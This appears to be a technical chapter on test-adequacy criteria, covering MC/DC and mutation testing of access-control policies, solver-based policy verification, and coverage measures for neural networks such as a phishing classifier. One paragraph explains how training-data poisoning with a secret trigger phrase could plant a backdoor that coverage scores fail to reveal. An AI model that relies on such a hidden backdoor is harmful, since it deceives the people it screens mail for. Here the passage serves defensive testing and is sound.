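Condition coverage treats a condition as a single unit, however many parts it has. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires every part to take both values and the tests to show that each part can change the outcome by itself. The criterion comes from aviation, where the guideline DO-178B requires it for the most critical software. Researchers have since adapted it to the neurons of a network. If n parts are joined by AND, MC/DC needs n + 1 tests, one in which every part is true and n in which exactly one part is false. Ten parts need 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

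Suppose the gateway uses this rule to decide who may open a shared mailbox:

    grant access if (employee AND managed device) OR override code

The company introduced the override code for employees whose devices had broken down, and its written policy allows only employees to use the code. The person who wrote the rule forgot that restriction. The table shows all eight possible requests, with T for true and F for false.

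| Employee (A) | Managed device (B) | Override code (C) | Gateway's verdict | Intended verdict | In the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | Grant | Grant | Yes |
| F | T | F | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| T | F | F | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| T | F | T | Grant | Grant | Yes |
| T | T | T | Grant | Grant | No |
| F | F | F | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| F | T | T | Grant | Refuse | No |
| F | F | T | Grant | Refuse | No |

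The four tests in the suite achieve full MC/DC. The verdict changes between TTF and FTF, which differ only in A, between TTF and TFF, which differ only in B, and between TFF and TFT, which differ only in C. An outsider with a code can still get in, with or without a managed device, but all four verdicts agree with the intended policy, so a stop rule of "full MC/DC and no failed test" would end testing before this is found. Checking all eight cases finds both faults, FTT and FFT.

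Only two four-test suites satisfy MC/DC for this rule. Both contain TTF, FTF and TFF, the only tests that can show the effects of A and B. The fourth test can be either TFT or FTT. The tester used TFT, which missed the fault, but FTT would have exposed it. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, MC/DC is valid for this rule but not reliable.

Structural coverage derives its test obligations from the rules as written. The second half of this rule omits the words "from employees only", so no obligation covers that restriction, and a test would check it only by chance. Every structural criterion has this limit, however strict, because a stricter one only requires more thorough testing of the existing text.

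### How many planted faults the tests catch

Researchers compare criteria using mutation analysis. They take a policy they assume is correct and make many copies, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a rule changed from permit to deny. The tests detect a mutant if at least one request gets a different verdict from it than from the original policy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, ideally excluding those that give the same verdict as the original on every request.

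Coverage predicted this score poorly from the start. Martin and colleagues generated 1,000 random requests for a default set of policies from Fedora, a system for managing digital documents, then picked 10 that achieved the same coverage. The full suite detected 80 percent of the mutants and the reduced suite 57 percent. The score fell from 94 to 78 percent on one smaller policy and from 77 to 69 percent on another, again with no change in coverage. They considered these losses acceptable because people have to check the answers by hand, and the reduced suites had 98 to 99 percent fewer requests. The trade looks worse for security testing, since an attacker needs only one of the faults that the smaller suite misses.

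Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied mutation testing to 11 access control policies. Requests from a tool designed to reach every rule achieved an average rule coverage of 98.6 percent and detected 59 percent of the mutants. Random requests averaged 89 percent coverage and detected 47 percent. The lowest detection rate, under 11 percent, was for mutants that changed how a policy resolves conflicts between rules. Some of these mutants may not have been faults, because the method of resolving conflicts makes no difference if no rules conflict, and the available analysis tool could not always identify such cases.

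The 2018 study by Xu and colleagues added the stricter criteria. It tested MC/DC and decision coverage, which requires tests that make every target and condition evaluate to true, to false and to an error (for example, because the request lacks a value that the rule needs). The same group tested four new policies in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2020). The table gives mutation scores in percent, with the new policies in the last four rows.

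| Policy | Rules | Rule coverage | Decision coverage | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kmarket | 12 | 63.6 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| fedora | 12 | 56.4 | 94.7 | 97.9 |
| conf | 15 | 55.1 | 86.9 | 100 |
| itrust | 64 | 49.9 | 62.9 | 100 |
| fedora2 | 32 | 36.7 | 55.1 | 56.5 |
| fedora3 | 212 | 27.6 | 51.1 | 51.5 |
| fedora4 | 612 | 26.0 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| fedora5 | 312 | 47.8 | 67.7 | 74.2 |

MC/DC scored between 51 and 74 percent on the new policies, which the researchers made by adding rules and more complex expressions to the fedora policy. The 2018 results had suggested that it finds nearly all mutants. All the mutants it missed came from four kinds of change. Three of these disable or delete a rule, and the other removes part of a target. MC/DC probably missed them because rules in the larger policies overlap. If two rules would each refuse a request, deleting one of them does not change the test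 result.

The mutation score also depends on which mutants, or planted faults, the researchers use, so it means little without a list of them. On the itrust policy, the 66 tests for decision coverage scored 62.9 percent with the study's full set of 14 kinds of mutant, but 100 percent with the eight kinds that most earlier work had used.

All of these experiments share a subtler problem. The researchers generated their tests and expected results from the correct policy, but a tester in a company has only the policy as written, faults included. Suppose an experimenter started from the gateway's intended policy, with one rule for employees on managed devices and another for employees with an override code. MC/DC for the second rule would require a request with a code from someone who is not an employee. That request would detect a mutant that omits the employee condition, and the experimenter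 would credit MC/DC with finding the fault. For the company's tester, who works from the faulty rule, MC/DC would not require that request, so the tester may miss the fault. The published scores are therefore likely to be too favourable for faults of omission, which let outsiders in.

### Deriving tests from mutants

Mutation can also supply new tests. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) shows that a request reveals a fault if and only if it meets three constraints. It must reach the faulty element (reachability), make that element give a different result from the correct one (necessity), and carry the difference through to the final decision (propagation). Rule coverage ensures reachability but little else, which explains many of its low scores.

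In a 2020 study, Xu and colleagues wrote these constraints out for each mutant and gave them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Any request the solver finds becomes a test. If no such request exists, the mutant is equivalent to the original. The resulting tests detected every non-equivalent mutant of every policy the researchers tried. The method works for XACML because the language has no loops. In general programs, loops multiply the possible paths and make the propagation constraint intractable.

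For the fedora4 policy, an optimised set of 640 mutation-based tests detected all the mutants, while 650 MC/DC tests detected about half, so the improvement did not come from running more tests. Finding the optimised set took about four hours. Without the optimisation, the tool needed only 74 seconds but produced 1,901 tests. In practice the larger set may take more work overall, since someone has to decide the correct answer to each request that the written policy does not clearly settle.

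Tests can achieve a perfect mutation score and still miss the gateway's fault if the mutants are of the wrong kind. For example, ten mutants can be made from the rule with the missing restriction. Four delete A, B, C or the whole of "A AND B", three negate A, B or C, two replace the AND with OR or the OR with AND, and one reverses the verdict. The four tests TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT detect all ten, so the mutation score is 100 percent, but the rule still lets the outsider in.

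A mutant that adds a condition helps here. If the tester changes "override code" to "employee AND override code", the mutant survives because all four tests give the same verdicts as before. Under the three constraints, the missing test is a request that does not already qualify under the first half of the rule, includes a code, and does not come from an employee. Two requests fit, FTT and FFT, and the gateway gets both wrong. The tester finds the fault by checking the written policy, under which the gateway should refuse outsiders.

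None of the 14 kinds of mutant in the studies by Xu and colleagues adds a condition to an existing rule. In their 2020 study, Xu and colleagues state that a policy that passes all the mutation-based tests is free from all the faults the mutants represent. This is true, but it helps only if the intended policy is among the mutants of the faulty one. Testers who worry about missing restrictions should therefore include, for each rule that grants access, mutants that each add a condition on one of the available attributes. With 400 rules and 10 yes-or-no attributes, there are up to 4,000 such mutants, which a solver can manage.

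### Checking every request with a solver

A solver can also check a property directly, without any tests. The tester states something that must always hold, such as "nobody except an employee gets access", and asks the solver for a request that breaks it. For the gateway's rule, the solver has to satisfy

(NOT A) AND ((A AND B) OR C)

It answers that A is false and C is true, which is the outsider with a code. After someone corrects the rule to "employee AND (managed device OR override code)", the formula becomes

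(NOT A) AND A AND (B OR C)

No values can make this formula true, because A would have to be both true and false. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that the property holds for every request. A tester could have tried all eight cases for three attributes by hand, but 40 yes-or-no attributes produce about 1.1 trillion cases, and free text such as domain names has no practical limit. A solver can analyse the formula as a whole instead of testing each case.

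Amazon applied such solvers to the access policies of its cloud service, AWS, in work cited by *Cedar* (2024). Amazon designed the policy language Cedar with this kind of analysis in mind and now uses it at scale in AWS products. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that translates Cedar policies into formulas for a solver. The translation is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that any property the analysis reports as holding does hold. Completeness means that the analysis can establish any property that holds. Decidability means that a method exists that always settles the question, though not necessarily quickly.

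The same technique compares two versions of a policy. The solver searches for a combination of a request and stored data about users and resources that one version allows and the other refuses. If none exists, the two versions are equivalent. After a rewrite meant to tidy the rules, a tester can use this to show that no decisions have changed, or to find an example of a request that now gets a different answer.

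Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The company could therefore fix its mailbox policy without changing the faulty rule, by adding a rule that forbids access unless the requester is an employee. But Cedar skips any rule that causes an error when evaluated. If a request lacked information that the forbid rule needs, Cedar would skip that rule and the override code would let the outsider in.

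Cedar's validator offers some protection here. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), it checks that every attribute a rule mentions is consistent with a schema, which declares the application's types of user, resource and attribute. This catches a misspelt attribute name when someone writes the rule. It doesn't establish that the data arriving at run time fit the schema, so tests still need to include requests with missing and malformed values. Xu and colleagues showed in 2018 that such requests matter in XACML too. On the Kmarket policy, adding them to an MC/DC suite raised the suite's mutation score from 90.9 to 97.7 percent.

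### What a proof assumes

A proof covers every request, but only for the stated property. "Nobody except an employee gets access" holds for a policy that refuses everyone, including employees with a valid code, so the company needs a second property specifying who must get access. Martin, Xie and Hu (2007), in *Assessing Quality of Policy Properties in Verification of Access Control Policies*, used mutation to judge whether a set of properties is adequate. If a mutant behaves differently from the original policy but satisfies every property, the properties don't cover that behaviour. A mutant of the gateway policy that lacks the override-code rule would still satisfy the employee property, showing the tester that the second property is missing. This check becomes more important when AI agents write policies under a verifier's guidance, as in *AutoCedar*, because a draft can satisfy every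 stated property and still grant more access than intended.

The proof also assumes that the attributes are correct. In the formula, A is either true or false, but the gateway has to determine whether a requester is an employee. If it uses the address check that labels mail from evil-example.com as INTERNAL, A is true for an attacker with a lookalike domain. The solver's result is still correct, but it applies to anyone the gateway classifies as an employee. A rule that relies on the classifier's phishing score has the same limitation.

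Formal analysis also assumes that the engine enforces the policy as the formula describes and that every request goes through the engine. In a 2006 study, Martin and colleagues ran 337 policies from the XACML test collection on an open-source engine from Sun. For 103 of them, the engine's decisions differed from the expected ones because it did not support some optional features of the language. A formal analysis of those 103 policies based on the standard would not have matched the engine's actual behavior.

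Finally, the solver must be correct, and a good test record is only moderate evidence that it is. *Testing and Debugging Techniques for Answer Set Solver Development* (2010) reports that running answer-set solvers on 8,850 randomly generated problems revealed no defects. The paper suggests that the generator may have been too simple to reveal them, because it used no knowledge of answer-set programs, and argues for purpose-built generators.

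Despite these assumptions, a proof of a well-chosen property is much stronger evidence than any coverage score if the solver can handle the policy. Because the proof depends on the assumptions, ordinary testing should then focus on the code that sets the attributes, the engine, and the points where a request might bypass the engine.

### Attacks on symbolic components

The criteria so far measure how thoroughly tests exercise the rules. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists the usual ones: policy coverage (the share of policies that the tests involve), rule coverage, condition coverage and the share of mutants detected. These criteria help more against some attacks than others.

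**Tampering with the knowledge base.** An attacker who can edit the rules, or the data behind them, can get past them without finding a flaw in them. A suitable obligation is to change one entry without authorisation in each file, directory or outside feed that the engine reads, and check that the gateway rejects the change or raises an alarm. The company can also rerun its tests against the live rules every night. An unauthorised edit is much like a mutant, so a suite with a high mutation score should detect many such edits. But an attacker can add a rule that grants access to a single invented address, which existing tests are unlikely to use. Using a solver to compare the live rules with the last approved version would reveal the added rule. This comparison does not protect the blocklist, because its contents are data that legitimately change every day. None of the four measures in the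 survey shows how hard it is for an attacker to alter the rules.

**Inputs that match no rule.** An attacker can look for requests that no rule covers, which get the policy's default decision. The obligation is to send, for each type of request, one that matches no rule and one that lacks a required value, and to check that the gateway refuses both. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes a type of mutant for this purpose that adds a new rule to the policy, so that only a request that previously got the default decision can reveal the difference. This gives the tester a countable criterion, but the high scores in the studies by Xu and colleagues do not validate it, because their 14 kinds of mutant leave this one out.

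**Conflicting rules.** Suppose one rule permits attachments from suppliers and another forbids attachments that contain macros (small programs inside a document). An attacker who controls a supplier's account can send a file that matches both, and the outcome depends on which rule takes precedence. In 2018, Xu and colleagues defined a criterion that requires a test request for every pair of permit and deny rules that can apply together. They measured it on the three policies where it made sense. Tests that met the criterion detected between 48 and 64 percent of the mutants, so it can supplement the other criteria but not replace them. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of rules. If half of the gateway's 400 rules permit and half deny, there are 40,000 pairs, although a solver can discard those that no request can satisfy.

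**Inputs that exhaust time or memory.** Some rules refer to themselves. The gateway might let a user read a mailbox on either of two grounds:

    X may read mailbox M if X owns M
    X may read mailbox M if Y has made X a delegate and Y may read M

Now suppose Ann makes Bob her delegate, and Bob makes Ann his. If Bob asks to read Carol's mailbox, a standard Prolog engine will check whether Ann may read it, then whether Bob may, then Ann again, and will never finish. Two ordinary requests, one from an owner and one from an owner's delegate, achieve full coverage of these rules and get correct verdicts, but don't reveal this problem. XACML policies avoid it because they have no loops, but a very large request may still slow an engine down.

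The tester must feed each self-referring rule circular and deeply nested data and require an answer within fixed limits, such as one second and 100 MB of memory. The tester must also check what the gateway does when it hits a limit, because an attacker gains access if it lets the request through and shuts the system down if it stops serving everyone. None of the coverage and mutation studies above measured how much time or memory a decision takes, so their scores are not evidence that rules stay within such limits. A tester can reasonably require every self-referring rule to run at several depths and over at least one cycle, but should present this as a judgement, not a validated criterion.

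## Measuring how much of a neural network the tests exercise

Code coverage is almost useless for testing the gateway's phishing classifier, because nearly every message runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input ran 100 percent of the code in most of the systems tested. Only the computed numbers differ between inputs, so researchers have derived test obligations from them, mostly from the outputs of individual neurons.

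### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues compared neurons to statements in a program. A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, much like a statement that has not run. They call a neuron active on an input if its output exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are active on at least one test. For a set of neurons N and a test suite T, it is

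NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and the bars count the members of a set. The single inputs that ran all the code had a neuron coverage below 10 percent.

Suppose one layer of the classifier has three neurons and the tester sends three messages.

| Message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
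| Newsletter | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Empty message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the invoice activates neuron 2 and the newsletter activates neuron 3, so neuron coverage is 2/3. The same three messages score 3/3 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0/3 at 0.95.

Full neuron coverage can be very easy to reach. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few inputs from the training data can be enough. Each neuron has to be active only once, regardless of which others are active at the same time. Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of untested behaviour with a network that tells cars from faces. It might mistake a clown for a car, because few pictures activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together. But their criterion does not require that combination, since a picture of an ordinary face and one of a red car would cover both neurons.

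### ETSI's version of the formula

ETSI's 2024 report on security testing, TR 104 066, defines neuron coverage differently, counting only neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for every test input. In the example, no neuron is active on all three messages, so the score is 0/3. The invoice alone would score 1/3, and adding the newsletter would reduce that to zero.

Under this definition, a new test can never raise coverage and often lowers it, which breaks Weyuker's axiom that adding tests must not make an adequate suite inadequate. The definition also breaks her axiom that an empty suite is never adequate, because with no tests every neuron trivially counts as active on all of them, and coverage is 100 percent.

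The mistake comes from the original paper. Pei and colleagues define the measure by "the number of unique activated neurons for all test inputs", which most readers would take to mean all the tests together. Their formula, however, has the symbol for "for all" where it should have "there exists". Their worked example doesn't reveal the error because it has only one input, which activates five of eight neurons under either reading. Their algorithm makes the intended meaning clear, since it records the neurons activated so far, tries to activate one that is missing, and stops when the record reaches the desired coverage.

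In later work, Sun and colleagues and *RobOT* (2021) both use the sensible reading, in which a neuron counts as covered if it is active on at least one test. ETSI's report copies the faulty formula and restates it in words, although its formulas for related measures correctly use "there exists". A tester who implements neuron coverage from that report should correct the formula first, and anyone who receives a score should ask which version of the formula produced it.

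### Ranges observed in training

A single threshold treats outputs of 0.6 and 0.9 alike. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced it with a range. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. They then divide each neuron's range into k equal sections and make every section an obligation. If Sᵢⁿ is section i of neuron n, k-multisection neuron coverage is

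KMNCov(T, k) = ∑ₙ |{Sᵢⁿ : out(n, x) ∈ Sᵢⁿ for some x ∈ T}| / (k × |N|)

If all three neurons in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training, dividing each range into four sections gives 12 obligations. The messages reach one section of neuron 1, two of neuron 2 and three of neuron 3, so the score is 6/12. Sun and colleagues restate the measure more strictly, counting a neuron as covered only if the tests reach all its sections, so under their version none of the three neurons is covered.

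A multisection score means little without k and the number of tests, because each test can reach at most one section per neuron, which limits the score from m tests to m/k. Ma and colleagues tested VGG-19, an image classifier with 16,168 neurons, on 5,000 images. With k set to 10,000, the highest possible score was 50 percent, and the images scored 13.5 percent. With k set to 1,000, the same images scored 32.2 percent.

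The measure is also poor at comparing individual tests. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single tests have the same multisection coverage. Each of the three messages scores 3/12 on its own, whether it is a fake invoice or empty.

Ma and colleagues added two measures for outputs outside the training range. Let U be the set of neurons that some test pushes above their training maximum, and L the set that some test pushes below their training minimum. Neuron boundary coverage counts both, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the first:

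NBCov(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)

SNACov(T) = |U| / |N|

No message in the example takes a neuron's output outside the range from 0 to 1, so the scores are 0/6 and 0/3. If these neurons output zero whenever their sum is negative, as many do, their output cannot fall below zero. Half of the six boundary obligations are then impossible to meet, just as some program paths cannot be executed by any input, a long-standing problem in testing. The highest achievable score is therefore 3/6.

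Boundary coverage also depends on where the boundaries are set. On LeNet-4, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, 10,000 ordinary test images gave a boundary coverage of 9.1 percent. When Ma and colleagues moved each boundary outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's output, coverage fell to 0.3 percent.

Their remaining measures rank the neurons within each layer. If topₖ(x, i) is the set of the k neurons in layer i with the highest outputs on input x, top-k neuron coverage is

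TKNCov(T, k) = |⋃ₓ ⋃ᵢ topₖ(x, i)| / |N|

With k = 1, neuron 2 has the highest output for the invoice and neuron 3 has the highest for the newsletter, so coverage is 2/3. The empty message produces a three-way tie, and the definition does not specify how to break it. *DeepGini* restates the rule so that a neuron is covered if its output is at least as high as the kth highest in its layer. Under that wording, the empty message alone gives full coverage, even though it activates no neurons.

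The table collects the scores for the three messages.

| Measure | Obligations met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Neurons 2 and 3 | 2/3 |
| Neuron coverage by ETSI's formula | None | 0/3 |
| Multisection coverage, four sections | 1 + 2 + 3 sections | 6/12 |
| Boundary coverage | None | 0/6 |
| Strong activation coverage | None | 0/3 |
| Top-1 coverage | Neurons 2 and 3, or all three if ties count | 2/3 or 3/3 |

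### Combinations within a layer

A suite may activate two neurons separately without activating both at once. Ma and colleagues addressed this by counting top-k patterns, the different combinations of the k most active neurons in each layer. This count can be too sensitive. With k = 1, the 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns on VGG-19, so the measure did little more than count the images. On LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, 10,000 images produced only 76 patterns.

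The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several other ways to measure a layer as a whole. DeepCT applies combinatorial testing to groups of neurons. If each neuron in the example is either above 0.5 or not, each pair has four possible joint states, so the three pairs create 12 obligations. The messages meet seven of them, and no message activates neurons 2 and 3 together.

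TensorFuzz instead treats the outputs of a layer as a point in space and starts a new cluster when a point is farther than a set limit from every earlier point. The points for the newsletter and the empty message are 0.6 apart, and the invoice is more than 0.9 from both. A limit of 0.5 therefore gives three clusters, and a limit of 0.8 gives two. Because there is no fixed total number of clusters, testers can use the count to tell whether they are still finding new behaviour, but not what share of it remains.

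According to the survey, NeuraL Coverage (NLC) also covers the neuron outputs of a whole layer, and it models them as continuous quantities. Measures that do this avoid dividing outputs into arbitrary sections, but a tester who wants to stop at some coverage value still has to justify that value.

### Effects of one layer on the next

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. They treat a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision, though either can also be a group of neurons. Covering such a pair takes two tests, and coverage is the share of pairs that the test suite covers. Two adjacent 1,000-neuron layers form a million pairs of single neurons.

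In sign-sign (SS) coverage, the condition neuron's sum must change sign between the two tests while every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and the decision neuron's sum must change sign too. Three variants replace a change of sign with a large change of value:

- Value-sign (VS): the condition neuron changes in value, no neuron in its layer changes sign, and the decision neuron changes sign.
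- Sign-value (SV): the condition neuron alone changes sign, and the decision neuron changes in value but not in sign.
- Value-value (VV): both change in value, and neither the condition neuron's layer nor the decision neuron changes sign.

The tester must decide what counts as a "large" change. Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum to at least double for SV and to grow at least fivefold for VV in their experiments, and they acknowledged that these thresholds were experimental.

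SS coverage is stricter than neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, because a neuron whose sum changes sign must be active on one of the two tests. It is less convincing as evidence of cause and effect. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with the toy network described earlier, but allow its inputs to be negative. Call the three neurons in the first hidden layer A, B and C, and the first neuron in the next layer D. Its sum is

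D = 2A − 7B + C

For the input (0.1, 0), A outputs 0.4 and the others output zero, so D is 0.8. For the input (0, −1), A's sum is negative, so it outputs zero, while B outputs 2, C still outputs zero, and D is −14. Between the two inputs, A and D change sign but B and C do not, since a sum of zero counts as positive. The two inputs therefore cover the pair (A, D), which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that A's change of sign independently affects D.

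The arithmetic instead suggests that B caused the change in D's sign. If B had stayed at zero, D would have been zero and its sign would not have changed. A neuron can keep its sign and still change enough to alter the result, unlike a condition in ordinary MC/DC, which has not changed at all if it stays true.

The example also depends on the negative input. A's sum is four times the first input plus the second, so it can never be negative if both inputs must lie between 0 and 1. No two tests could then cover any pair with A as the condition.

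### Distance from the training data

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposes a score for how unusual a single input is, which none of these measures gives. The score is based on the activation trace a(x), the list of neuron outputs on input x. For example, the fake invoice has the trace (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). An input is surprising if its trace is unlike those of the training data.

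Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. For m training inputs x₁ to xₘ,

f(x) = (1/m) ∑ᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

where K is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby traces more weight. A trace in a crowded region has a high density and low surprise. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.01 gives an LSA of 4.6, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

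Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) works for classifiers. Let p be the training input with the nearest trace among those that the network puts in the same class as x, and let q be the training input nearest to p from any other class. Then

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(p)‖ / ‖a(p) − a(q)‖

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the classifier labels the invoice as phishing, the nearest phishing trace in training is (0.2, 0.6, 0.4), and the nearest genuine trace to that one is (0.2, 0.6, 1.0). The distances are 0.3 and 0.6, so the DSA is 0.5. Kim and colleagues did not use DSA where there are no classes, as in predicting a steering angle.

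To score a whole suite, Kim and colleagues divide the range from 0 to an upper bound U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. If the three messages have DSAs of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.7, they fill three of four buckets when U is 2 but only two of four when U is 4. The measure needs an upper bound because surprise has no natural maximum, and because Kim and colleagues consider extremely surprising inputs likely to be irrelevant, like a photograph of a traffic sign sent to an animal classifier. A security tester has less reason to exclude such inputs, because an attacker can send the mail gateway anything. The bound should therefore come from what the gateway accepts, not from what looks like normal mail.

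Suppose an attacker has poisoned the training data with phishing messages that contain a secret phrase and are labelled genuine. A new phishing message with the phrase may then have a trace close to the planted ones, and the classifier may put it in the same class. Its surprise value would be low, and an ordinary newsletter could fill the same bucket without the tests ever including the phrase. Multisection and boundary coverage have the same weakness, since the planted messages help set the ranges that count as normal. A high score on any of these measures is therefore no evidence that a backdoor is absent.

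### Using the score to find new tests

Coverage can also guide a search for new inputs. DeepXplore starts with an unlabelled input that several similar networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j and one neuron n that no test has yet activated, and then alters the input in small steps to increase

∑ₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms favor inputs that make network j disagree with the others, and the last favors inputs that raise the neuron's output above its threshold. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. At each step the program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the total. When the networks disagree, the program saves the input as a test.

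Pei and colleagues found an average of one such input per second on a laptop. The inputs achieved 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. However, the method needs several networks for the same task, so the company would have to train or obtain at least one more phishing classifier. It is also harder to apply to text. A program can brighten a pixel slightly, but there may be no word that differs slightly from "invoice" in the direction of the gradient. Pei and colleagues round the gradient for features that take only whole numbers, but rounding does not guarantee a readable message.

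Coverage-guided fuzzing does not need gradients. A fuzzer takes an existing input, changes it at random, runs the network on it, and keeps the changed input for further changes if coverage has increased. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes several tools that build on this loop. DLFuzz makes small changes to an image to activate more neurons and checks whether the prediction changes. TensorFuzz adds noise and looks for layer outputs unlike earlier ones. DeepHunter can use several coverage measures as feedback, and DeepSmartFuzzer searches for the sequences of changes that raise coverage most.

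The choice of coverage measure determines which inputs a fuzzer keeps, and the search is useful only if the fuzzer keeps some new inputs but not nearly all of them. Once neuron coverage reaches 100 percent, no further input can raise it, so it no longer guides the fuzzer. With top-k patterns on a network like VGG-19, almost any new image increases coverage, so the fuzzer keeps nearly everything.

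The changes must also preserve the correct answer, or the fuzzer will report false errors. For images, Li and colleagues allow a small share of the pixels to change by any amount. If more pixels change, none may change by more than a set fraction of 255. This rule would not suit email, where changing one digit can redirect a payment and adding "not" can reverse a request. A fuzzer for the phishing classifier might instead swap words from an approved list or insert invisible characters, with people checking a sample to confirm that the messages are still phishing.

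Li and colleagues also try to raise multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage together. They describe a conflict in which covering more of a neuron's normal range reduces coverage of its boundaries. Neither score can fall as the suite grows, but a new test can raise only one of them for a given neuron, because the neuron's output on one input is either inside its training range or outside it. A tester with time for only 1,000 tests has to divide them between the normal range and the boundaries.

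### What the measures cost

All the measures so far require access to the outputs of individual neurons, but the amount of computation varies widely.

| Measure | Also needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron and top-k coverage | Nothing | One run of the network per test |
| Multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | Training data | One run per training input before testing starts |
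| SS, VS, SV and VV coverage | Weights or gradients, to generate tests | A search for two suitable inputs for each pair of neurons |
| LSA and DSA | Training data and its stored traces | A comparison of each test with many training traces |

Preparing to measure multisection coverage on ImageNet, the image collection used with VGG-19, requires running more than 1.4 million training images through the network. Storage is a smaller problem. ResNet-50, another network in the study by Ma and colleagues, has 94,059 neurons. With 10,000 sections per neuron, there are about 941 million obligations, and recording one bit for each would take about 118 megabytes.

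Sun and colleagues used two methods to find the inputs that their criteria require. The first fixes which neurons are active, so that part of the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. A standard solver can then find a suitable input if one exists for that pattern. On ten small digit-recognition networks, this method reached 86.7 to 100 percent SS coverage on a laptop. For networks with millions of neurons, they used a gradient search, which scales better but may miss inputs that exist, so a failed search does not show that an obligation is impossible to meet.

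Surprise adequacy takes more computation as the data grow. Calculating DSA directly for the 10,000 test and 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, takes about 600 million distance calculations. Kim and colleagues reduced the computation for LSA by using only one layer and ignoring neurons whose outputs barely vary, but the score then depends on which layer the tester picks. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) came with a faster program for the same calculations, which cut the time by up to 97 percent.

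### Measures that need no access to the network

These measures suit the company's own classifier, but not an assistant whose supplier reveals only its answers. (Language models also need their own measures.) One alternative is to measure how diverse the test inputs are. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) studied such measures for image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, reasoning that similar tests are likely to reveal the same faults.

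Geometric diversity describes each test by a list of features, scaled from 0 to 1. If V is the table with one row of features per test, the diversity of a suite S is

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two tests with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Replacing the second with (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, lowers the score to 0.36. Aghababaeyan and colleagues extracted the features with VGG-16, a separate image network, so they did not have to run the network under test. For email, the tester would need a different extractor, and any difference it ignores will not affect the score.

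The geometric diversity score is zero if two tests have the same features, or if there are more tests than features. It can also fall when the tester adds a useful test. For example, the tests (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) score 1, and adding (0.6, 0, 0.5) lowers the score to 0.25 even though it introduces a feature that the others lack. Geometric diversity is therefore suitable for comparing test suites of equal size, but not for setting a fixed threshold at which to stop testing.

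Normalised compression distance relies on a compression program, which can store similar items together in less space. If C(S) is the compressed size of a suite, the calculation starts with

NCD₁(S) = (C(S) − minₛ C({s})) / maxₛ C(S without s)

Two messages that compress to 1,000 bytes each score 0.1 if they compress to 1,100 bytes together, and 0.95 if they compress to 1,950 bytes together. For larger suites, the final score is the highest value of NCD₁ for the suite or any subset of it, so adding a test cannot lower the score. Twenty tests have about a million subsets, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

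This measure works on text as well as images, but a tester can easily inflate it by adding random characters to every message, because random characters hardly compress. More importantly, a compression program treats the same attack in English, German and Japanese as three very different inputs, so a suite may score well and still contain only one kind of attack.

A tester can also measure how much of the input distribution the suite covers. If the tester divides ordinary mail into parts by language and file format, and pᵢ is the share of mail in part i, this coverage is the sum of pᵢ over all parts with at least one test. The tester can estimate it from just a sample of the company's mail. Some test generators also favor typical inputs. Li and colleagues describe one, SINVAD, that searches only among images resembling the training distribution, which helps avoid meaningless tests.

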